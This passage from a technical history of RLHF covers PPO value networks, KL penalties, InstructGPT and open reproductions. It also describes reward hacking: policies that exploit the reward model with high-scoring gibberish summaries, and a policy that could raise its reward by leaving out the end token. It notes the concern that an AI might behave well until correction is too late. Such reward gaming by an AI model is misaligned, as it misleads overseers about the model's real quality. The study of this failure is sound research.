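and backpropagation carries it into all the layers below. A large value error therefore changes the weights that choose tokens, whether or not the change helps to choose better ones. In 2019 $w$ started at zero, so the value loss left the transformer alone on the first step, but not after that. The 2020 team reports that such updates can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. A value network with its own parameters cannot do this.

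The team tested the change by comparing the reward model's scores after training with shared and with separate networks. Separate networks scored clearly higher, but the test did not measure labelers' preferences. The paper also does not say whether the separate value network in this test started from the reward model. If it did, the result combines the effect of separating the networks with the effect of that starting point.

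A separate value network has the disadvantage of using more memory. The team kept the weights in 32-bit precision during reinforcement learning and used the Adam optimizer, which stores two more numbers per weight. With 32-bit gradients, a trainable network takes 16 bytes per weight, or about 107 gigabytes at 6.7 billion weights. Including the frozen reference and reward models brings the total to about 161 gigabytes with a shared network and 268 with separate ones, before counting activations. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that some practitioners still share parameters to save memory.

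Two recent systems share the transformer between the policy and the value function but limit the harm from sharing it. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains a model to navigate by sound and depth images, prevents the value loss from updating the shared layers, so the value head can use only the features the policy already computes. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains the value function before PPO begins, so that its early, nearly random errors do not disturb PPO training. Without this warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

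Bad value predictions still affect the policy through the advantages, even when the value network has separate weights. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a separate, full-size value network and tracks its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. Without a warm-up, explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. With a warm-up, it never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

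### Starting from the reward model

A separate value network can start from any model of the same architecture, and the 2020 team initialized theirs from the reward model. This makes sense because the value network has to predict the score that the reward model will give. The summarization models used this initialization before InstructGPT, which Lambert credits with establishing it as a standard.

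The copy is not a working value function, however, because the reward model's outputs before the last token are not meaningful scores. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the output is −4.87 after the first token of a summary, −7.04 a few tokens later and 0.65 at the end. A value network with the same weights would start by predicting −4.87 for a summary that scores 0.65. Training has to correct these predictions, but the features that distinguish good summaries from bad ones remain useful.

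Results in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) are consistent with this. Value networks initialized from the reward model had larger losses in the first few PPO iterations than those initialized from the supervised model, but after about 20 iterations their losses were lower and the policy earned higher rewards. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) also reports, from preliminary experiments, that the reward model was a much better starting point. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that training converged to similar results from either starting point. The evidence for short responses therefore favors the reward model but is not conclusive. Later work on long reasoning answers found that initializing from the reward model could make training fail.

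### Settings and the zero point of the reward

| Setting | GPT-2 on TL;DR, 2019 | 1.3B model, 2020 | 6.7B model, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Head on the policy | Separate network | Separate network |
| Starting policy | Original GPT-2 | Supervised model | Supervised model |
| Responses sampled | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 | 256 |
| PPO epochs per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
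| Initial learning rate | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| γ and λ | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and 0.95 |
| β | 0.03, fixed | 0.05, fixed | 0.05, fixed |
| Score of 0 means | Average of the starting model | Average of the reference summaries | Average of the reference summaries |

The last row reflects a small change in normalization. The team shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0 but, unlike in 2019, did not rescale them. A one-point difference therefore still meant a predicted 73 percent preference for the higher-scoring summary. If the reward model is right, a summary scoring 2 should beat a reference summary scoring 0 about 88 percent of the time. The two values of β are not directly comparable because a point represents a different strength of preference in each recipe.

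### What β controls

The team published the final KL divergence from the supervised model for several PPO policies. They trained four versions of the reward model as labels accumulated.

| β | Policy size | Reward model | Final KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.3B | First version | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 1.3B | Third version | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 1.3B | Third version | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.3B | Third version | 19.0 |
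| 0.05 | 1.3B | Fourth version | 18.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.7B | Fourth version | 14.0 |

The run at 0.35 used a different reward model and an earlier supervised model, so only the three runs with the third reward model are directly comparable. Among these, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 made the divergence five times as large.

β acts as a price. At 0.10, one extra point of reward is worth up to 10 nats of additional divergence, and at 0.05 it is worth up to 20. The effect on the final divergence can be more than proportional. If the supervised model's scores follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the best policy for a given β has a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so halving β quadruples it. The measured factor of five is not far off, although PPO stops short of the best policy and there was only one run at each setting.

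The same KL coefficient β can lead to very different amounts of drift. At β = 0.05, the two final policies ended at 18.0 and 14.0 nats. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the recipe with the same β, two of their 1-billion-parameter runs reached about 50 and 85 nats. Over a summary of 48 tokens, the longest allowed, 19 nats is about 0.40 per token, close to the 0.42 implied by the 2019 target of 10 nats for 24-token sentiment continuations.

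### Over-optimizing the reward model

To find out how far PPO could optimize a policy before the reward model's scores became unreliable, the team trained policies against the third reward model with a range of β values. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as the predictions rose.

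A policy that had drifted 250 nats wrote strange summaries. One, for a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of unrelated posts followed much the same template, with a "despite" phrase ending in three question marks and often a plea such as "pls halp", but they still gave the rough gist of each post. In the two high-divergence runs of Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the model's summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. Those policies had learned to run words together without spaces, yet they earned higher reward than the policies in other runs, even after the KL penalty.

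This failure differs from the copying in 2019, when labelers liked the copied summaries and the reward model predicted their preferences correctly. This time labelers disliked the gibberish, but the reward model scored it highly. Careful instructions can help with the first problem, but the second calls for labels on the kind of text that the policy produces. For the fourth reward model, about 8,300 of the roughly 17,600 comparisons added since the third version were between summaries from the PPO policies trained at β = 0.07 and 0.05. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less.

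Human labels are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models, ran PPO against those, and tracked the true score throughout. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score fitted

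$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. The score rises, peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. A larger policy, perhaps surprisingly, peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty had no advantage over early stopping in their setup, though they caution that this result may depend on other settings.

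A more recent study relates the safe amount of drift to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

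In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. Aouad and colleagues reweighted responses from the starting model or used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, instead of training policies with PPO. This difference matters when choosing a KL limit, because the 2020 team had found that best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward were about equally good, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. Best-of-512 has a divergence of only 5.2 nats.

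### Results and the effect of length

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. The rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was around 70 percent.

Part of the PPO policies' advantage came from the length of their summaries. The team had kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and the policies learned to write near the upper limit, which let them cover more of the post. To control for length, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the identity of the two models and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths. The larger policy's preference rate fell to about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

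The reward model favored long summaries more than people did. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other labelers preferred the edited version about 76 percent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 63 or 66 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures).

Training with PPO did not lead to heavy copying again. The team measured how much of each summary's sequence of word pairs also appeared, in the same order, in the post. The share was 46 percent for the larger PPO policy and 49 percent for the supervised model of the same size. Better labels probably contributed, but the supervised starting point and the larger models may have too, and no experiment separated these causes.

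The comparison with supervised training also does not account for labeling time. Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the team lacked the resources to have people spend as long writing high-quality summaries to train a supervised model. PPO training added about 320 GPU-days for the larger policy.

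## InstructGPT in 2022: the recipe for a general assistant

Summarization is a single task, and it is fairly clear what a good summary looks like. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the 2020 recipe to prompts that customers typed into the company's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Nearly half of these prompts asked for open-ended writing, and only 4 percent asked for a summary. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, started from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

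About 40 contractors supplied the labels. They wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for supervised training and ranked the models' responses to about 33,000 prompts. PPO used 31,000 prompts and needed no labels.

Each ranking covered four to nine responses, and nine responses give 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response turned up in as many as eight separate updates. The team instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. This also saved compute, because the reward model had to score each response only once.

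### The PPO settings

The team kept much of the 2020 setup. They applied a KL penalty to the reward at each token, and the value network was a separate transformer initialized from the reward model. They also shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written responses averaged 0, without rescaling them. The clip range was 0.2.

| Setting | Summarization, 6.7B policy, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
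|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 6.7B | 1.3B, 6B and 175B |
| Reward model and value network | 6.7B each | 6B each, for every policy |
| Longest response | 48 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
| Responses sampled | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 256 | 512, in 8 minibatches of 64 |
| PPO epochs per batch | 4 | 1 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| γ and λ | 1 and 0.95 | 1 and not stated |
| Policy learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁶, falling linearly | Constant after a 10-batch warm-up |
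| Value network learning rate | Not stated separately | 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 175B policy |
| Averaging of weights | None reported | Decay rate 0.992 |

These numbers work out to 500 batches and 4,000 gradient steps, with each prompt used about eight times. The bigger change was using each response for one gradient step instead of four. The clip can affect only the last seven of a batch's eight minibatches, because the policy has not yet changed when training on the first.

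For the two smaller policies, the team tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ and kept the checkpoints that labelers rated highest. For the largest policy, the team had enough compute to try only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶. Of five batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 tested on the 1.3B model, 512 did best in the labelers' ratings. Minibatches of 32 were slightly better than 64, but the team chose 64 because it used the GPUs more fully.

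The program also kept a running average of the weights. Each update combined 99.2 percent of the old average with 0.8 percent of the current weights, so the average covered roughly the last 125 updates and smoothed out the noise of single steps.

The 175B policy was trained with a 6B value network, about one-thirtieth its size. A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a value network. At 16 bytes per trainable weight, as in the earlier calculation for the 2020 models, a 175B value network would also take about 2.8 terabytes of memory, compared with about 96 gigabytes for a 6B one. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies. This suggests that the value network can be much smaller than the policy, but the reward model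 and value network changed size together, so the comparison does not isolate the value network's effect.

The KL penalty still mattered. Labelers gave low ratings to policies trained with the penalty's coefficient, β, set to 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

### PPO-ptx: adding the pretraining loss

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some other tasks. The team called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what its users want. They feared that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer unaligned models.

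Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary language-model training into PPO. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ the reference model and $z$ a passage from the data used to pretrain GPT-3. The coefficient $c$ is 27.8. (The paper calls it γ, but it is unrelated to the discount factor.) With $c = 0$ the formula reduces to plain PPO. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

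The second term is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, with no reward, advantage or clip. For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient and adds 27.8 times the gradient on the pretraining passages. The team used eight pretraining passages for every sampled response, or about 2 million in all, which doubled the training time. With only four per response, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but took several times as long.

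The table gives results for the 175B models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Few-shot prompts included worked examples, and zero-shot prompts did not. The scores are F1 for SQuADv2 and DROP, BLEU for translation and percent correct for HellaSwag. The last column shows the share of the gap between GPT-3 and plain PPO that the pretraining loss closed.

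| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
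| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | All |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | All |

Most of the damage was therefore reversible. Zero-shot DROP is the exception, and there the supervised model had already lost most of the points, so PPO was probably not the main cause. (The split is approximate. PPO started from a different supervised model, trained for 2 epochs instead of 16 and with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in.)

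A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for the pretraining term. The team tried values of β up to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3B model and used GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty measures drift only on responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covers all kinds of web text, including kinds that customers rarely asked for.

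The pretraining loss also made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. But it made the models less truthful than plain PPO did, especially the small one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative was 19 percent for the 1.3B GPT-3, 52 percent after plain PPO and 29 percent after PPO-ptx. At 175B, the shares were 25, 75 and 69 percent. The pretraining loss did not protect benchmark scores indefinitely either. When the team doubled the length of training for the 1.3B model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but slowly fell below them.

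Some later recipes for reasoning models also add a supervised loss to PPO, but on the policy's own correct answers instead of web text.

### Human preferences and compute

In 85 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. The figure fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Labelers also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

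GPT-3 is a weak baseline, though, because OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model gives a better idea of what PPO contributed, and labelers preferred InstructGPT in 73 percent of those comparisons. The pretraining loss made little difference to their preferences. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favored InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced some, so the policy had not just learned the preferences of the labelers who trained it.

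On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it also followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. The team had told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and left the question of refusals to later work.

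Training InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3. The 175B PPO-ptx run used 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used for pretraining, and supervised training used 4.9. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. These figures cover single training runs and leave out the labelers' pay.

### The KL penalty at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta soon published recipes for assistants that used the same clip range of 0.2 but much weaker KL penalties. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Llama 2* (2023) described Meta's chat models, whose weights anyone could download. The table lists each recipe's KL coefficient, β, with the scale of its reward.

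| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 175B | 52B | 70B |
| β | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 (7B, 13B) or 0.005 (34B, 70B) |
| KL that costs one point | 50 nats | 1,000 nats | 100 or 200 nats |
| Meaning of one point | 73% predicted preference | 73% predicted preference | One standard deviation of the scores |
| PPO epochs per batch | 1 | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 |
| Pretraining loss during PPO | Yes | No | No |

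Bai and colleagues used their reward model's raw score and said their only good reason was precedent. They suspected that punishing bad responses more heavily might work better. They also thought the KL penalty might be unnecessary, since the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats and the penalty therefore subtracted less than 0.1 point.

That is hard to reconcile with the low ratings InstructGPT received at β = 0. Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh comparisons, which may explain this by correcting some of the errors that a KL penalty otherwise keeps the policy from exploiting. Bai and colleagues still found over-optimization when they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and ran PPO against one of them. The two models' scores showed similar progress for about 150,000 samples. After that, scores from the model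 used for training became increasingly inflated.

Anthropic's larger models also avoided the alignment tax without a pretraining loss. After PPO, its 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot benchmarks, while its small models got much worse. Plain PPO lowered the 175B InstructGPT model's score on HellaSwag but raised the score of Anthropic's 52B model, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The starting policies also differed. Instead of fine-tuning on written demonstrations, Anthropic trained the model to reproduce, without a prompt, the predictions it made when given a long prompt containing examples of good behavior. Half the text for this step came from pretraining data, which may have helped preserve the model's abilities, although no experiment tested this.

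Meta's reward was more elaborate, with one reward model scoring helpfulness and another scoring safety, each from 0 to 1. Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then applied the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6, and so spreads out scores close to 1. It whitened the results, much as OpenAI had in 2019, to keep training stable and the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

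Until the fourth version of its chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling, which is best-of-N sampling followed by supervised training on the selected responses. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model for 200 to 400 batches of 512 responses, which took between 18 and 37 hours for the 70B model.

### Did this work speed up AI?

The InstructGPT team argued that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Some people concerned with AI safety worried that if reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models more useful and therefore more profitable, the resulting money could speed up the development of dangerous systems.

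Paul Christiano, who had led the OpenAI team behind the 2020 summarization paper, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that he had always expected simple RLHF to run into trouble, because people cannot always judge an action's consequences and because an AI might behave well until it is too late to correct it. But proposed remedies such as debate also require learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so someone first had to show that the basic version worked.

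He thought the acceleration was small because imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and because other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. He also thought that holding it back could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. That would leave less time to study systems close to the dangerous level, the period when he expected most of the useful safety work to happen.

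Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also did not think that others would soon have done the same. The only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

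Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success came mainly from its free, easy chat interface and the public's outdated idea of what language models could do. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka identified this as the likely crux of their disagreement. He considered RLHF much more flexible, especially for stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

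The participants compared two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised learning on highly rated model outputs, and text-davinci-003, trained with PPO. Christiano judged the difference between them real but modest, though other commenters noted that their training data might also differ. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which reportedly had supervised training but no RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older supervised models did not. Another suggestion was that RLHF improves a model's good responses only slightly but does more to prevent bad ones, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product.

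InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over the supervised model only partly supports Habryka's view. The supervised model had learned from human demonstrations, but a developer without PPO could also have trained on the model's own best outputs, as Meta did. Labelers' preferences also do not translate directly into investment.

Habryka's and Christiano's estimates ended up closer than their first exchanges suggested. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano accepted as plausible. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward building such systems. In a footnote added much later,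 Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had sped up powerful AI by a few days.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the safety researchers' work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something earlier and in a different way matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the work harmful overall.

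Christiano was more persuaded by the objection that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked better at small scale. Most of the follow-up work on methods such as debate did not go well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected it to start giving interesting results on much smaller models, and his estimate of the size needed was off by a factor of about 100.

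## Open reproductions: the details the papers left out

OpenAI's papers give PPO's objective and main settings, but many choices that affect training appear only in code. OpenAI released code for the 2019 and 2020 papers, and Shengyi Huang led two projects to reproduce the results. In 2023, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the 2019 sentiment and descriptiveness tasks in PyTorch. In 2024, a larger team repeated the summarization work and described 25 details of the procedure.

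Even running the original 2019 code was difficult. It needs TensorFlow 1, an old version of Google's machine learning library. Of the machines the 2023 team considered, only one type worked, which had eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs and cost $31.21 an hour to rent from Amazon. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so the team substituted similar datasets. On the two style tasks, the new program's learning curves were nearly identical to the original's. The team left out summarization, where one run took almost four days and cost close to $3,000. The reward rose in that run, but the samples did not show the selective copying that the 2019 paper had described.

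### Correct probabilities

For every sampled token, PPO compares the probability under the current policy with the probabilities under the policy that generated the batch and under the reference model. A numerical error in any of these three probabilities has the same effect as a change in the policy. Both reproductions switch off dropout partly for this reason. With dropout on, the KL penalty would count drift that had not happened.

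Sampling temperature can cause a similar error. To sample at a temperature of 0.7, the program divides the logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities, by 0.7. It has to do the same when it calculates log-probabilities for training. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 1, the policy picks the likelier token 81 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.7, but a program that omits the division in training records 73 percent. The gradient is then computed for a different distribution from the one that produced the samples. Subtracting a baseline could also bias the gradient, because the proof that it doesn't assumes that the two distributions are the same. In an informal test by the 2023 team, leaving out the division made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and hurt performance.

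Padding can change the probabilities a model computes, because GPT-2 takes each token's position as part of its input. Prompts in a batch differ in length, so the program fills the short ones up with padding tokens. For example, if the prompt "usually" is followed by two padding tokens and then the response ", he would", OpenAI's code numbers the six positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The response gets positions 1, 2 and 3, the same as without padding. Simple counting would give it 3, 4 and 5, and the model would return different probabilities for the same text. Hugging Face's software already corrects the positions during generation, and the output collapsed when the team also supplied them by hand at that stage.

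Some numerical differences are small enough to ignore. The 2024 team trained its reward models with padding on the right, but generation requires it on the left. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, switching sides changed the average score by about 0.0005 points.

### A stable scale

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens the token rewards after adding the KL penalty, but keeps their mean:

$$r' = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu,$$

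where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the minibatch. The 2023 post has an example with nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0. Their mean is 1.6 and their standard deviation 0.258. Whitening turns the lowest into 0.05 and the highest into 3.15, and the mean stays at 1.6.

The code whitens the advantages too, this time shifting their mean to 0. The four advantages in the earlier GAE example were 0.442, 0.361, 0.590 and 0.200. If they were the whole batch, whitening would turn them into 0.31, −0.26, 1.36 and −1.41. All four tokens came from a successful response and had positive advantages, yet PPO would make two of them less likely. This matters little in a large batch, where the mean is close to 0 before whitening, but in a small one a token's advantage depends heavily on which other responses are in the minibatch.

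The value loss has its own clip, which OpenAI's papers on language models do not describe. If $V$ is the new prediction, $V_{\text{old}}$ the prediction when the batch was generated, and $\hat{V}$ the target, the loss for one token is

$$\max\Big[(V - \hat{V})^2,\ \big(\operatorname{clip}(V,\, V_{\text{old}} - 0.2,\, V_{\text{old}} + 0.2) - \hat{V}\big)^2\Big].$$

Suppose the old prediction was 0.5 and the target is 1. If the new prediction $V$ is 0.8 and is clipped to 0.7, the unclipped squared error is 0.04 and the clipped one is 0.09. The loss takes the larger error, which does not depend on $V$, so the token's value loss has no gradient to raise the prediction further. If the new prediction falls to 0.2, the unclipped error is larger, and its gradient moves the prediction back up.

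This clip depends on the reward's units, unlike the clip on probability ratios. A limit of 0.2 is loose for rewards between 0 and 1 but tight for reward-model scores of several points. In an earlier example, a value network copied from a reward model initially predicted −4.87 for a summary that scored 0.65. At 0.2 per batch, correcting that prediction would take about 28 batches. The 2024 runs had roughly 1,950 batches, so the delay would have mattered little.

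The starting weights of the output layers also differ. The 2019 value head starts at zero, while the reward model's output layer starts with small random weights. The 2020 paper gives the spread of these random weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state, but its code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the code's value is about 45 times as large.

### Responses that end

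Many programs also use the end token for padding. Supervised training ignores padding, so it would ignore the end token too, and the model would never learn to stop. The 2024 team therefore advises using a separate padding token.

The reward model's score is also read at the end token, so a response without that token has no valid score. The 2024 program gives such responses a fixed reward of −1, as the 2019 code did for continuations without a full stop. The team suspected but could not confirm that OpenAI had done the same in 2020. Their trained policies always learned to end their summaries.

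A fixed score of −1 for responses without an end token is only a penalty if finished responses usually score higher. The 2019 setup ensured this by setting the starting model's average score to 0. The summarization recipe instead sets the average score of the human-written references to 0, and a weak policy can score far below that. The 2024 team's largest reward model gave one example summary from a supervised model a score of −3.4. A policy that usually scored that low would increase its reward by leaving out the end token.

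### Where Adam adds epsilon

The most surprising finding of the 2023 reproduction concerns Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam scales them up to correct for this. If $\hat{m}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the corrected averages and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, PyTorch changes a weight by

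$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the clip range) prevents division by almost zero. TensorFlow adds it before the correction instead of after, which is equivalent to

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon/\sqrt{1 - b_2^{\,t}}},$$

where $t$ is the step number and $b_2$ the decay rate of the squared average, usually 0.999. On the first step, this makes TensorFlow's effective epsilon 32 times as large as PyTorch's. After 100 steps it is 3.2 times as large, and after 1,000 steps the difference is only 26 percent.

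The effect is greatest for weights with small gradients. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and a weight's first gradient is also $10^{-5}$, PyTorch changes the weight by 0.5 times the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.03 times, a sixteenfold difference. For a gradient of $10^{-3}$, the figures are 0.99 and 0.76.

To measure the effect on PPO, Huang and colleagues recorded prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with three versions of Adam. The table shows how far the policy had moved after two epochs.

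| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam written in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the policy that generated the batch | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Tokens outside the clip range | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The third version closely reproduces the original numbers, which is strong evidence that the position of epsilon caused the difference. The ratio of 1.81 also shows that the clip, with its limit of 1.2, can do little about a large early step.

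With the smallest GPT-2, both versions of Adam gave roughly similar performance, but with the largest, PyTorch's version caused bigger spikes in reward and KL divergence. In one sentiment run, the KL reached 17.5 nats, although the controller's target was 6. Two teams could therefore report the same learning rate and epsilon and still train differently. The 2024 paper does not include this difference among its 25 details, and its runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with an epsilon of $10^{-5}$.

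### Twelve summarization runs

The 2024 reproduction used Pythia models, a public family of language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI had tuned the learning rate separately for supervised training, the reward model and PPO, but the reproduction used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for all three stages at every size. Training was repeated with four random seeds at each size. Most PPO settings followed the 2020 paper.

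Larger models did better at each stage. The reward models predicted human choices 63, 67 and 69 percent of the time, from smallest to largest. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's figure of around 70 percent for its larger policy came from human labelers, so it is not directly comparable to the 80 percent from GPT-3.5.

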